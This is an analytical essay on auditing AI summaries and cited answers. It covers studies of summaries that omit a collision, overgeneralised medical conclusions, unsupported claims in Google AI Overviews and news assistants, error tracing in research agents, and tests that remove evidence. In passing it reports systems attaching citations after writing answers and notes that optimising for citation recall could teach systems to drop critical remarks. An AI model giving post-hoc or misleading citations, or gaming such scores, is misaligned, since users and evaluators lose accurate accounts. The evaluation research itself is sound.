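*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) provides the most striking case of a missing main event. The study used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up again. The clips differ only in whether the road sign is a stop sign or a yield sign. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times, and the prompt asked for a factual, neutral account of at least 300 words.

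Khusainov's Russian report, *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026), describes 20 summaries of a film in which a car hits a pedestrian. Nineteen did not mention the collision, and one stated that the pedestrian never entered the road. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the 19 central details the researchers had chosen in advance. Since 300 words is enough to describe 25 seconds of film, lack of space does not explain the omissions. Details also need to be weighted by importance, because if all 19 counted equally, a summary that omitted only the collision would score about 95%.

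Flash-Lite had the lowest error rate of the models discussed from Vectara's newer board, yet at least nine of its ten crash summaries omitted the crash. These results are only loosely comparable because Vectara's sources are texts, whereas a system summarizing a video may omit a collision because it never detected it. Video systems often process only a sample of the frames, so they can miss a brief impact. A simple control would be to ask the same system whether the car hit anyone. If it answered yes, it had the information but left it out, which could also happen with a text. Otherwise, the fault would lie in its processing of the video.

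The sample is also very small. The twenty summaries cover two almost identical clips, so they are effectively repeated descriptions of one event. Neither system was among the strongest available when the paper appeared. The figures show that a long, fluent summary can miss the main event, but they can't be used to estimate how often current systems do so.

### What a wrong summary does to memory

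People who witnessed an event may not notice a bad summary of it. In the second half of the study, American adults watched one of the clips and read a summary of it 24 to 48 hours later. The researchers had edited one of ChatGPT's better summaries to name either the sign the participant had seen or the other one. Participants then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video itself. The analysis covered 328 people.

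Of the participants whose summary named the correct sign, 83.6% chose the right answer, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong sign, which is slightly worse than guessing. Participants averaged 91.4% on the other 11 questions, so the misled group had not simply forgotten the clip. Who they believed had written the summary made no significant difference. Khusainov reports that 46.3% of the misled participants who believed it was written by an AI got the sign right, compared with 43.4% of those who believed it was written by a professional transcriber.

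The gap of almost 39 points probably overstates the damage, because the correct summaries would have reminded some people of a sign they had forgotten. A two-choice question also can't distinguish people whose memory had changed from people who trusted the text over their memory. The researchers inserted a contradiction rather than an omission, so the experiment did not test whether people who read a summary that leaves out the collision would begin to forget it.

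Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) found that errors planted in an AI-generated report distorted people's memory of an incident, and that two safeguards, one of them active review, protected people only partly (*Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*). Annotators should therefore keep the source open while they check a summary, however well they think they remember the source.

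### When a finding becomes a general truth

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, made the main attempt to measure overstated conclusions. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Coders then classified the conclusions of each source and each summary. A text counted as "generalised" if it contained at least one of the following, and otherwise as "restricted":

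- a generic, which is a claim about a whole category with no quantity attached ("The drug helps people with insomnia")
- a result in the present tense ("The drug shortens the time to fall asleep")
- a recommendation ("Doctors should consider the drug for mild insomnia")

Generics do not specify how many cases they cover. "Children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) report in *Generics in science communication* that lay people, scientists and language models interpret such claims differently.

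The coding was fairly reliable. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them, and kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. The results below are for the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a generalised conclusion. The accuracy prompt was an instruction to the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Generalised, simple prompt | Generalised, accuracy prompt |
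|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Most of the errors made conclusions broader. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 restricted abstracts and narrowed only 3 of the 20 generalised ones, a greater imbalance than careless copying would produce.

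Asking for accuracy led to more generalised conclusions from every model in the table that received both prompts, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the whole study, it raised the odds of such a conclusion by a factor of 1.9. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively suggest that the prompt may work like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, which makes them think of one. It seems at least as likely to me that a model asked to be careful writes more, which gives it more chances to include a generalised conclusion. The regressions do not control for length. A prompt that asks the model to keep the population, duration and comparison of each result would be a better test than one that asks for accuracy in general.

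The headline ratios also make the difference sound larger than it is. The paper reports that Llama 3.3 was 39 times as likely as the abstracts to generalise, but this is a ratio of odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The share that generalised was 20% for the abstracts and 89% for Llama 3.3, about four and a half times as high, which is still a very bad result.

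The paper's advice to prefer Claude is also less secure than it looks. The paper classes ChatGPT-4.5 as significantly different from the abstracts (p = 0.047) but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet (p = 0.064), although the two models' results differed by only one summary in 100. Neither p-value meets the paper's stricter threshold of 0.025 for this analysis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised twice as often as the abstracts did, and a larger sample might well have made that difference significant.

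### Does shortening always lose qualifications?

Any summary must leave something out, and cutting qualifications is an obvious way to save words. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that some broadening is part of a summary's job, because readers want to know what a study means and scientists themselves go well beyond their abstracts when they discuss their results. On this view, Peters and Chin-Yee measured a departure from cautious wording without showing that the broader claims were unreasonable.

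He is right about the coding rule, which counts minor and potentially serious changes as the same failure. In one of the paper's own examples of overgeneralisation, a summary says that bariatric surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers in adults with obesity, where the abstract has "was associated". That change would mislead few readers. In another example, the source found that weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". It dropped the duration and added a claim about safety, which could affect what a doctor prescribes.

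The argument from brevity is weaker, because people have to shorten too. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise the same papers for clinicians. The experts' summaries did not generalise significantly more often than the articles. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, that ratio would put the models at 68%. So experts, at least when writing for other experts, can condense a trial without turning its result into a general truth. The paper acknowledges that university press officers might do much worse.

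Abstracts may also present results more confidently than the rest of the paper. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model rated the strength of papers' main results from different sections. In some fields, it rated the results as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study used one model and a few journals from a single publisher, but it suggests that a summary can match the paper's abstract and still be more confident than the full paper.

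A human baseline is informative only if people and machines summarise the same documents. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports faithfulness of 88.9% for machine summaries of prostate cancer papers and 61.6% for plain-language summaries by experts. The expert summaries came from a different collection and were written for a different audience, so the gap could reflect the documents, the audience or the summariser.

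All ten models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now old, and there is little evidence on newer ones. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the same generalisations, but he used only one article, the study itself. Anyone evaluating a current system will probably have to run the test on it themselves.

Suitable texts are easy to construct. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) recommends plain control texts alongside texts in which every claim applies only to a stated region, period or group, such as a 12% rise in the use of digital advice tools among retail clients in Asia and the Pacific in one quarter. For each claim that a summary keeps, the evaluator records whether its limits survive, and counts a change of tense separately from a change in who the claim covers or what it recommends. People who know the subject then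 summarise the same texts to the same word limit. If they keep "mild" in nine out of ten summaries of the insomnia trial and the system keeps it in only four, the word limit does not explain the system's omissions.

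## Auditing answers that cite their sources

A summariser works from a document that someone gives it, whereas a search assistant finds its own documents, writes one answer from them and attaches links. Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of many search pages, work this way, as do ChatGPT and Perplexity when they search the web. The links should let readers check the answer, but a link can lead to no page at all, to a page that doesn't contain the claim, or to a page that contains it but is a poor source for it.

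An audit of such an answer has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims, as for any other summary.
2. Open every citation and save a copy of the page.
3. Judge whether the page supports the claim it is attached to.
4. Judge whether the page deserved to be cited for that claim.

The two usual scores, citation recall and citation precision, cover only the third step.

### Citation recall and citation precision

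Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang used both measures in a 2023 study of generative search engines, and a benchmark called ALCE automated them the same year.

Suppose an answer about the insomnia drug has 10 statements and 12 citations. One statement has no citation, and another has only one, to a page that doesn't mention it. The other eight statements are fully supported by their 11 citations, although two of the 11 lead to irrelevant pages. Recall is 8/10, or 80%, and precision is 9/12, or 75%.

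A system can easily inflate either precision or recall while the other stays low. If it attaches every page it found to every sentence, it will have high recall and poor precision. If it gives only one correct citation in a ten-sentence answer, it will have 100% precision but 10% recall.

The scores also depend on rules that auditors often leave in an appendix. The first is how to score sentences without a citation. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, a model judge decides whether such a sentence needs a citation, and a sentence that needs one scores 0 on recall. An evaluator who ignored uncited sentences would report 8/9, or 89%, in the example.

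Auditors also need a rule for partial support. Under the precision prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC*, a citation counts if the cited text supports some key points of the statement. That is reasonable when a statement needs two pages to support it, but Source A would also count as a citation for the sentence with the wrong figure of 19 minutes, since it confirms everything else in that sentence. The sentence would still fail on recall, which requires full support.

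Some cited links don't open. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), 3 to 13% of cited web addresses are invented, and audits that assume every cited page exists overestimate reliability. If one of the three bad citations in the example had an invented address and the evaluator dropped it as "unavailable", precision would rise from 75% to 82%.

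### Google's AI Overviews

About one claim in nine had no support in the cited pages when Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, audited Google's generated answers. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they sent Google 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 returned an overview. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with the text of the cited pages. It gave the 98,020 claims five labels:

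| Label | Share of claims | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | A cited page states the claim |
| Vague | 4.4% | The pages support it only in broader terms |
| Omitted | 7.0% | No cited page mentions it |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | A cited page contradicts it |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The cited pages conflict |

The last three make up the 11.0% that the study counts as unsupported. For instance, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but the cited pages described a flyby.

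The 11.0% rate of unsupported claims could be too high or too low. Xu and colleagues did not open social media pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Some pages had also changed before the crawler reached them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mostly because the searches were for weather forecasts and the temperatures had changed. The rate could be too low because the model sometimes judged claims too generously. Two annotators checked 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and found two such errors and no others, one among the "clear" verdicts and one among the "vague". If one in 20 of all claims with those labels were in fact unsupported, the rate would rise by about four percentage points. A range of 5 to 15% is therefore a fairer estimate than 11.0%.

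As with summaries, the error rate depends on whether one counts claims or whole overviews. Only 42% of the overviews had support for every claim, so 58% were faulty under the strict rule that one unsupported claim makes an overview faulty. If errors were independent, an 11% error rate over 13 claims would make 78% of overviews faulty, so the errors cluster in some overviews.

Health looked like one of the safest subjects in this study, with 94.8% of claims supported, but only 74 of the overviews were about health. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues found much lower support in *Does the Citation Matter?* (September 2026). They sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, and a classifier called HallOumi marked 47.1% of the cited statements as supported. People who labelled 100 statements judged 67 of them supported. HallOumi had passed 51 of those 67 and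 3 of the other 33. Correcting for these mistakes, with the same formula as for any other checker, gives an estimate of 56.7% supported (95% interval 45 to 69).

That figure still leaves out 4,996 factual statements that Google left uncited. Citation recall counts them as failures, which lowers it to about 40%.

A third audit, by the AI company Oumi for *The New York Times*, used SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The three are hard to compare:

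| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues | Oumi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, half of them on sport | Long health questions | Short factual questions |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi, corrected | HallOumi++ |
| What had support | 89% of claims | 57% of cited statements | 44% of correct answers |

Agnoli and colleagues attribute their lower figure partly to harder questions. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since support in their own data fell only from 52% on the simplest questions to 46% on the most complex. The way each study checked claims may matter more. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page cited anywhere in the overview, whereas Agnoli and colleagues used only the pages attached to the statement, as a reader clicking the link would. A claim linked to the wrong page can pass the first test if another cited page supports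 it, but it fails the second.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the doctors' marking schemes, and the accuracy grades did not correlate with citation support (0.01). Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. One explanation they offer is that the system writes its answer first and then looks for pages to match. In the newspaper's test, the share of correct answers rose to 91% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

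Google said that this test had "serious holes" and, according to TechSpot, objected that the questions do not resemble real searches. Oumi also has a commercial interest, since it offers tools for building checkers like the one it used. Another difficulty for all three audits is that the same search can return a different overview seconds later. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) cites a study in which even whether an overview appeared was inconsistent for 33% of queries. An auditor should therefore run each question several times and report how much the scores vary.

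### The broadcasters' audit of news answers

Journalists did the judging in EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint project of the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists rated more than 3,000 answers on five criteria:

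- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations
- sourcing: whether the sources given support the claims
- whether the answer separates opinion from fact
- editorialising: whether it adds a point of view and attributes it to the broadcaster
- context: whether a non-expert would get enough to understand the answer

For each criterion, an answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, a significant issue was an error that could materially mislead a reader. The percentages below come from the 2,709 answers to 30 questions that all the broadcasters used.

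| Significant issues | All | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Context | 14% | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers, with little difference between the assistants (18 to 22%). Gemini was about as accurate as the others but far worse at sourcing. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant sourcing problems would have been 18%.

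The wording of the questions may have contributed to that. Every question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Gemini often wrote "according to" the broadcaster without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. The EBU report found such claims in 54% of Gemini's answers and at most 4% of any other assistant's, and suggests the instruction as a possible cause. Few people would phrase a question that way, so the 72% may overstate what the public would have seen.

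The organisers started with questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and kept those on which most of the broadcasters had published something. They did not choose questions to trip the assistants up, but three assistants still named Francis as Pope in answers to at least one broadcaster, a month after his death.

An earlier BBC round, with answers from December 2024, allows a rough comparison. Among answers rated by the BBC, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237), and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. Chance alone would rarely produce a 14-point fall in samples of that size, but the two rounds differed in other ways. The first used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, which probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was. The organisers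 also had to fix the second set of questions further in advance, so it contained fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle worst.

The free versions ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, so the audit can't show how current assistants perform. It also didn't cover the paid versions available in mid-2025. People still use its figures. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated the 45% figure when reporting the EBU's call for rules that recognise public broadcasters as "anchors of trust".

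Another weakness is that the broadcasters supplied the judges, and they also want more control over their content and more prominent links to it. As precautions, the organisers hid the names of the assistants, and project teams rechecked every issue that a journalist had rated as significant. Rechecking removes unfounded complaints, but it does not settle how bad an error must be to count as significant. The method section also gives no figure for how often two journalists agreed. If people outside the broadcasters rated the same answers, their ratings would show whether the broadcasters' journalists were stricter.

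The audit has no human comparison either. The EBU report accepts that all media organisations occasionally make the same type of error, and argues that they have processes for correcting them, but gives no error rate for journalists. Strict rules can penalise human writing too, as they did the BBC journalists' summaries in the study by Maynez and colleagues. To get a baseline, the organisers could have asked reporters to answer the same 30 questions with links, and mixed their answers with the machines'.

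As a partial comparison with human practice, *GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey in which 39 of 94 academic authors said they copied references without checking them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers did not check references thoroughly. The survey measured habits rather than error rates, but it suggests that human accuracy would be some way short of perfect.

The Columbia Journalism Review reports that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight search tools on articles from 20 publishers (see also Fortune, 2025). Some tools invented links, and some cited syndicated or copied versions of an article instead of the original. Citation recall would miss the second fault because a copy can still support the claim, but it sends the reader to the wrong publisher and may lack later corrections. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee accurate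 citations.

### Agents that write research reports

Research agents search the web for minutes or hours, then write a long report with citations. On one 2025 benchmark cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search linked to pages that supported the claim. On a later benchmark, built from 100 tasks people had given Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

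Such scores don't show where a mistake arose. A typical agent is several models working in a chain. "Searchers" condense web pages, "researchers" write notes from the condensed text, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare the process to a game of telephone. Their audit checks each model's output against that model's input and sorts the errors into four types. The examples here are invented.

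| Error | Notes received | Sentence written |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "9 minutes sooner [A]" | "19 minutes sooner [A]" |
| Reliance on uncited input | "Few side effects" | "The drug has few side effects [A]" |
| Uncited output | "9 minutes sooner [A]" | "9 minutes sooner" |
| Insufficient citations | "9 minutes [A]", "30 minutes [B]" | "Studies report gains of 9 and 30 minutes [A]" |

They applied this to three leading open-source agents, using 20 research requests and up to 10 sentences per request from each role. The table gives the share of sentences with an error.

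| Role | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher (summaries) | 62% | 1% | 15% |
| Researcher | 71% | 47% | 50% |
| Reporter (writes chapters) | no such role | 62% | no such role |
| Orchestrator | 31% | 17% | 93% |

Condensing one page at a time was the most reliable step. AI-Q's searcher, the only one that summarised all the pages from a search together, did much worse than the other two. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator ran on a much smaller model than the other two orchestrators, which may explain its 93%.

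An error in a note matters only if it reaches the report, so Hirsch and colleagues also traced the errors in finished reports to their origin. In AI-Q, 85% came from the orchestrator. About 31% of those were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, where the notes contained the information but the citation was missing or incomplete. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and giving it original passages instead of the researchers' notes raised citation recall by 5 points.

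This audit used a small model, GPT-5 mini, as its judge. The model chose the same label as people on 76% of 50 test sentences, all from AI-Q, so the audit's percentages are approximate. Developers can act on the traces, which makes them more useful than the totals.

Auditing these reports by hand is slow. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two specialists checked 20 runs, each with about 155 actions and 286 claims. At 10 to 20 seconds per item, one pass took each person 25 to 50 hours. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.83), but 20 seconds is not long enough to evaluate an unfamiliar source. The broadcasters' journalists reported that checking a single news answer could take several hours. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that agents should link every key claim to the specific evidence for it and keep the effort of checking low. When the evidence is in a 100-page report,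 a link alone doesn't meet that standard, but adding the quoted passage and its page number would.

### How often users check

Few users do any of this checking. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025. People clicked a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

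The 1% figure slightly understates clicking because it counts only the first three links in each overview. It also doesn't measure negligence, since someone who wants to know when a match starts has little reason to read the source. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the overviews caused people to click less, although the difference remained after the researchers allowed for query type and individual habits.

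Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. This gave the students a reason to check the references, although the researchers didn't mention them. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Self-reports suggest more activity. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

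Users can also question an answer within the chat. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of conversations. When people replied to an answer that contained something checkable, 28.7% of their replies asked for support or disputed the answer. Asking "Are you sure?" is a weak check because the reply comes from the system that made the claim. The records don't show whether users clicked on sources, but the answers often had no links. About 32% of the checkable answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, and only 1.3% contained a written-out web address.

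### A perfect score for a bad source

In the broadcasters' audit, Copilot told a user worried about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. If the article reported a trial at the time, a checker that compares only the answer with the article would pass the citation. The fault is in the choice of source, the fourth step of the audit. The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained more generally that the assistants treated all sources "as equally reliable", putting personal blogs beside established news organisations without comment.

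Some audits do score the sources. Xu and colleagues used a website credibility rating from 0 to 1, on which Reuters gets 1.00 and Facebook 0.41. Pages cited in Google's overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the results on the first search page, but the top three results scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources. Agnoli and colleagues checked whether each health page named its authors, gave its references, showed its dates and disclosed its funding, among other things. The overviews' sources scored slightly lower than the top five search results on four of six measures. Most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies disappears when both comparisons use only the top few search results.

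Ratings like these describe a publisher's reputation or how well a page is documented. Source B, the insomnia drug study with the impossible interval, could appear in a respected journal with named authors, a recent date, full references and a funding statement. It would get full marks, and someone would still have to read the numbers to find the flaw.

Citation scores are even less help. The single sentence "The drug brings sleep forward by 30 minutes", with a link to Source B, gets 100% for both recall and precision. Now consider a better answer:

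> A placebo-controlled trial found a gain of 9 minutes [A]. A study without a placebo group reported 30 minutes [B]. The second study's interval is too narrow to be believable, so the first is the better guide.

Neither source contains the third sentence. A judge that requires a citation for it will give the answer a recall of 67% and score it below the uncritical answer. Training a system to maximise citation recall could therefore teach it to leave out such remarks. Scoring them separately, against the figures in the source, avoids this.

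Even an answer that cites only Source A, the better study, does not prove that the system chose it for its quality. The search engine may have listed that study first.

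## Testing whether an answer depends on the evidence supplied

A system can cite a good source that had no effect on its answer, for instance by adding the link after writing the answer. An evaluator therefore has to check whether a system uses its sources before testing whether it judges them critically.

Asking a system whether its answer depends on a document does not settle the question. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four models a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is. When the document named Paris, the models typically answered "Paris" and credited the document. When the document was irrelevant, they gave the same answer and credited their own knowledge. The answer therefore did not depend on the document, though crediting it in the first case was natural. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers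 or Heuristic Followers?*, asked Llama 3.1 70B which of about nine documents would change its answer most if removed, then deleted each in turn to check. The model picked the right document for only 26% of questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing.

The alternative is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Suppose Source A, the insomnia trial, says that people fell asleep 9 minutes sooner, and the question is how much sooner they fell asleep. If the evaluator deletes the sentence containing that figure, and the figure appears nowhere else in the text, a system that relies on the evidence should reply that the text doesn't give one. If the evaluator replaces the 9 with a 4, the answer should be 4 minutes. If the evaluator only moves the sentence, rewords it or prints it three times, the answer should still be 9 minutes.

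### Removing the evidence

In this invented example, a system answers five questions about a full report of the trial. For each question, the evaluator deletes the passage the system cited and asks again in a new conversation.

| Question | Support left in the report | Before | After | Right answer after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much sooner did the drug group fall asleep? | None | 9 minutes | Not stated | Not stated |
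| How long did the trial last? | None | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | Not stated |
| How severe was the insomnia? | None | Mild | Severe | Not stated |
| How many adults took part? | "120 in each group" | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| What did the comparison group take? | A table heading | A placebo | Not stated | A placebo |

Three of the five answers changed (60%), but only two of the five are right after removal. The system may have guessed the 12 weeks. It made up a replacement for "mild", and it didn't answer the placebo question although the report still mentions the placebo. A removal test therefore needs two scores, one for cases where the answer should change and one for cases where it shouldn't. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives separate scores for its search agent, which responded correctly to 92% of edits that preserved the meaning and 69% of edits that changed it.

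Models can be surprisingly bad at keeping a conclusion that has lost one of its supports. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, gave ten open-weight models a simple rule: choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. In one version, candidate B has both priority and the highest score. When the researchers withdrew the priority, B was still the right choice, but the models got this version right only 46.7% of the time. When the withdrawal did make another candidate the right choice, they were right 93.1% of the time. Writing a brief reason first raised the lower figure to 74.5%. A test that counted every change as a success would have rewarded the mistake. (The models could still see the withdrawn statement, and the announcement may have hinted that the answer ought to change. Deleting the passage and starting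 afresh avoids both problems.)

Removal tests also need baselines. If repeating a question changes 5% of the answers, a change in 8% after removal means little. Asking the questions with no document shows which ones the system can answer from memory or by guessing. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes an extreme case in a benchmark of questions about cause and effect. Deleting information needed for a unique answer lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, and simple features of the questions were enough to explain high scores.

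When a test removes documents from a large set, the remaining ones should keep their original labels, as in *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026), because renumbering them would itself change the citations. For an agent that searches in several steps, *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes deleting one document from the results of one search and replaying the run from that point, so that everything before the deletion stays the same.

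### Fact-Ablated Evaluation

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Fact-Ablated Evaluation, which tests fact-checking systems by removing the evidence they cite. A model receives a claim and a set of numbered sentences, then returns a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information) and the numbers of the sentences that justify it. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, repeating this for four rounds.

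They used only claims that the full text supports or refutes. Once the evidence is gone, the right verdict is "not enough information", so accuracy measured against the original labels should fall to zero. Their main score is

immediate sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after the first removal / accuracy before it)

A score of 1 means that none of the correct verdicts remained correct after the first removal. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 87% to 39%, which gives a score of 1 − 39/87, or 0.55.

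The table covers FEVER, a set of claims that people wrote to be checked against Wikipedia. The accuracies after removal are calculated from the paper's scores. The last column gives the share of the human-annotated evidence sentences that the model cited at the start.

| Model | Accuracy with full text | After first removal | After fourth removal | Evidence cited at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
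| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 39% | 19% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% | 67% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 27% | 4% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with removals | 96% | 1% | 0% | 86% |

Deng and colleagues' results don't show that off-the-shelf models rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence, as they conclude. For three of the four off-the-shelf models, more than half of the correct verdicts disappeared at the first removal. Many of the others may have survived because the text still contained evidence for them. The models had cited only about two thirds of the annotated evidence, and some of the remaining third would have justified the same verdict. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this problem of redundant evidence.

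The later rounds help to separate leftover evidence from memory. Deleting sentences removes evidence but doesn't affect a model's memory, so verdicts based on memory should survive every round. Flash-Lite's accuracy fell to 1%, which suggests that leftover evidence explains most of the 20% after the first removal. Memory is a more likely explanation for GPT-4o mini and Llama, which still gave the correct verdict on 19% and 27% of claims after four rounds. These figures may be inflated, though, because models sometimes cited no sentence, or one that didn't exist, which left nothing to delete.

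On the other three datasets, which contain claims about general science, climate and COVID-19, GPT-4o mini's accuracy after four rounds was only 1 to 2%. If the model memorized Wikipedia facts better than research findings, that could explain the low accuracy on the science and COVID-19 claims, but not on the climate claims, whose evidence also came from Wikipedia. Another possible explanation is that four rounds of deletion removed nearly all of the shorter texts, such as the abstracts used as evidence for the science claims.

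Ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training on claims with their evidence and correct verdicts, raised Llama's accuracy to 96%, but removing the evidence then made hardly any difference. The usual accuracy score therefore cannot distinguish a checker that reads the evidence from one that ignores its absence. The model may have ignored missing evidence partly because Deng and colleagues had excluded claims whose correct verdict was "not enough information", so it never saw a case in training where it should abstain. Their own method adds such cases by pairing each claim with a copy of the text that lacks the evidence. With this training, the model abstained almost every time the evidence was missing, with no real loss of accuracy on FEVER. On the climate claims, accuracy was 75%, against 84% with ordinary fine-tuning.

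### Changing only the order, number or wording

Experiments on persuasion change how the evidence looks. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and paragraphs from real web pages that argue for "yes" or "no". They showed a model one paragraph from each side, in both orders, and asked for an answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer the paragraph supported.

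They then edited the paragraphs arguing for "yes". As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, as did adding a single sentence that made the paragraph's position obvious. Scientific references, extra information and a more objective tone made no difference or lowered the win rate.

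Wan and colleagues see this as a gap between models and people, who do respond to references and tone when they judge credibility. It's less clear that the models were wrong. A language model wrote the edits, so the added references provided no new evidence, and a careful reader would have had no reason to be swayed by them. The effect of the opening line is harder to defend, because the line adds no information.

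Naphade extended the design from pairs to groups with GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 contested questions and 15,058 web documents. In the main experiment, on a sample of 200 questions, a model first answered from memory and then received up to ten documents that opposed its answer, either different documents or paraphrases of a single one. Across four models, different documents reversed 63 to 68% of answers and paraphrases reversed 70 to 77%. Different documents were more effective when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more effective as the number grew.

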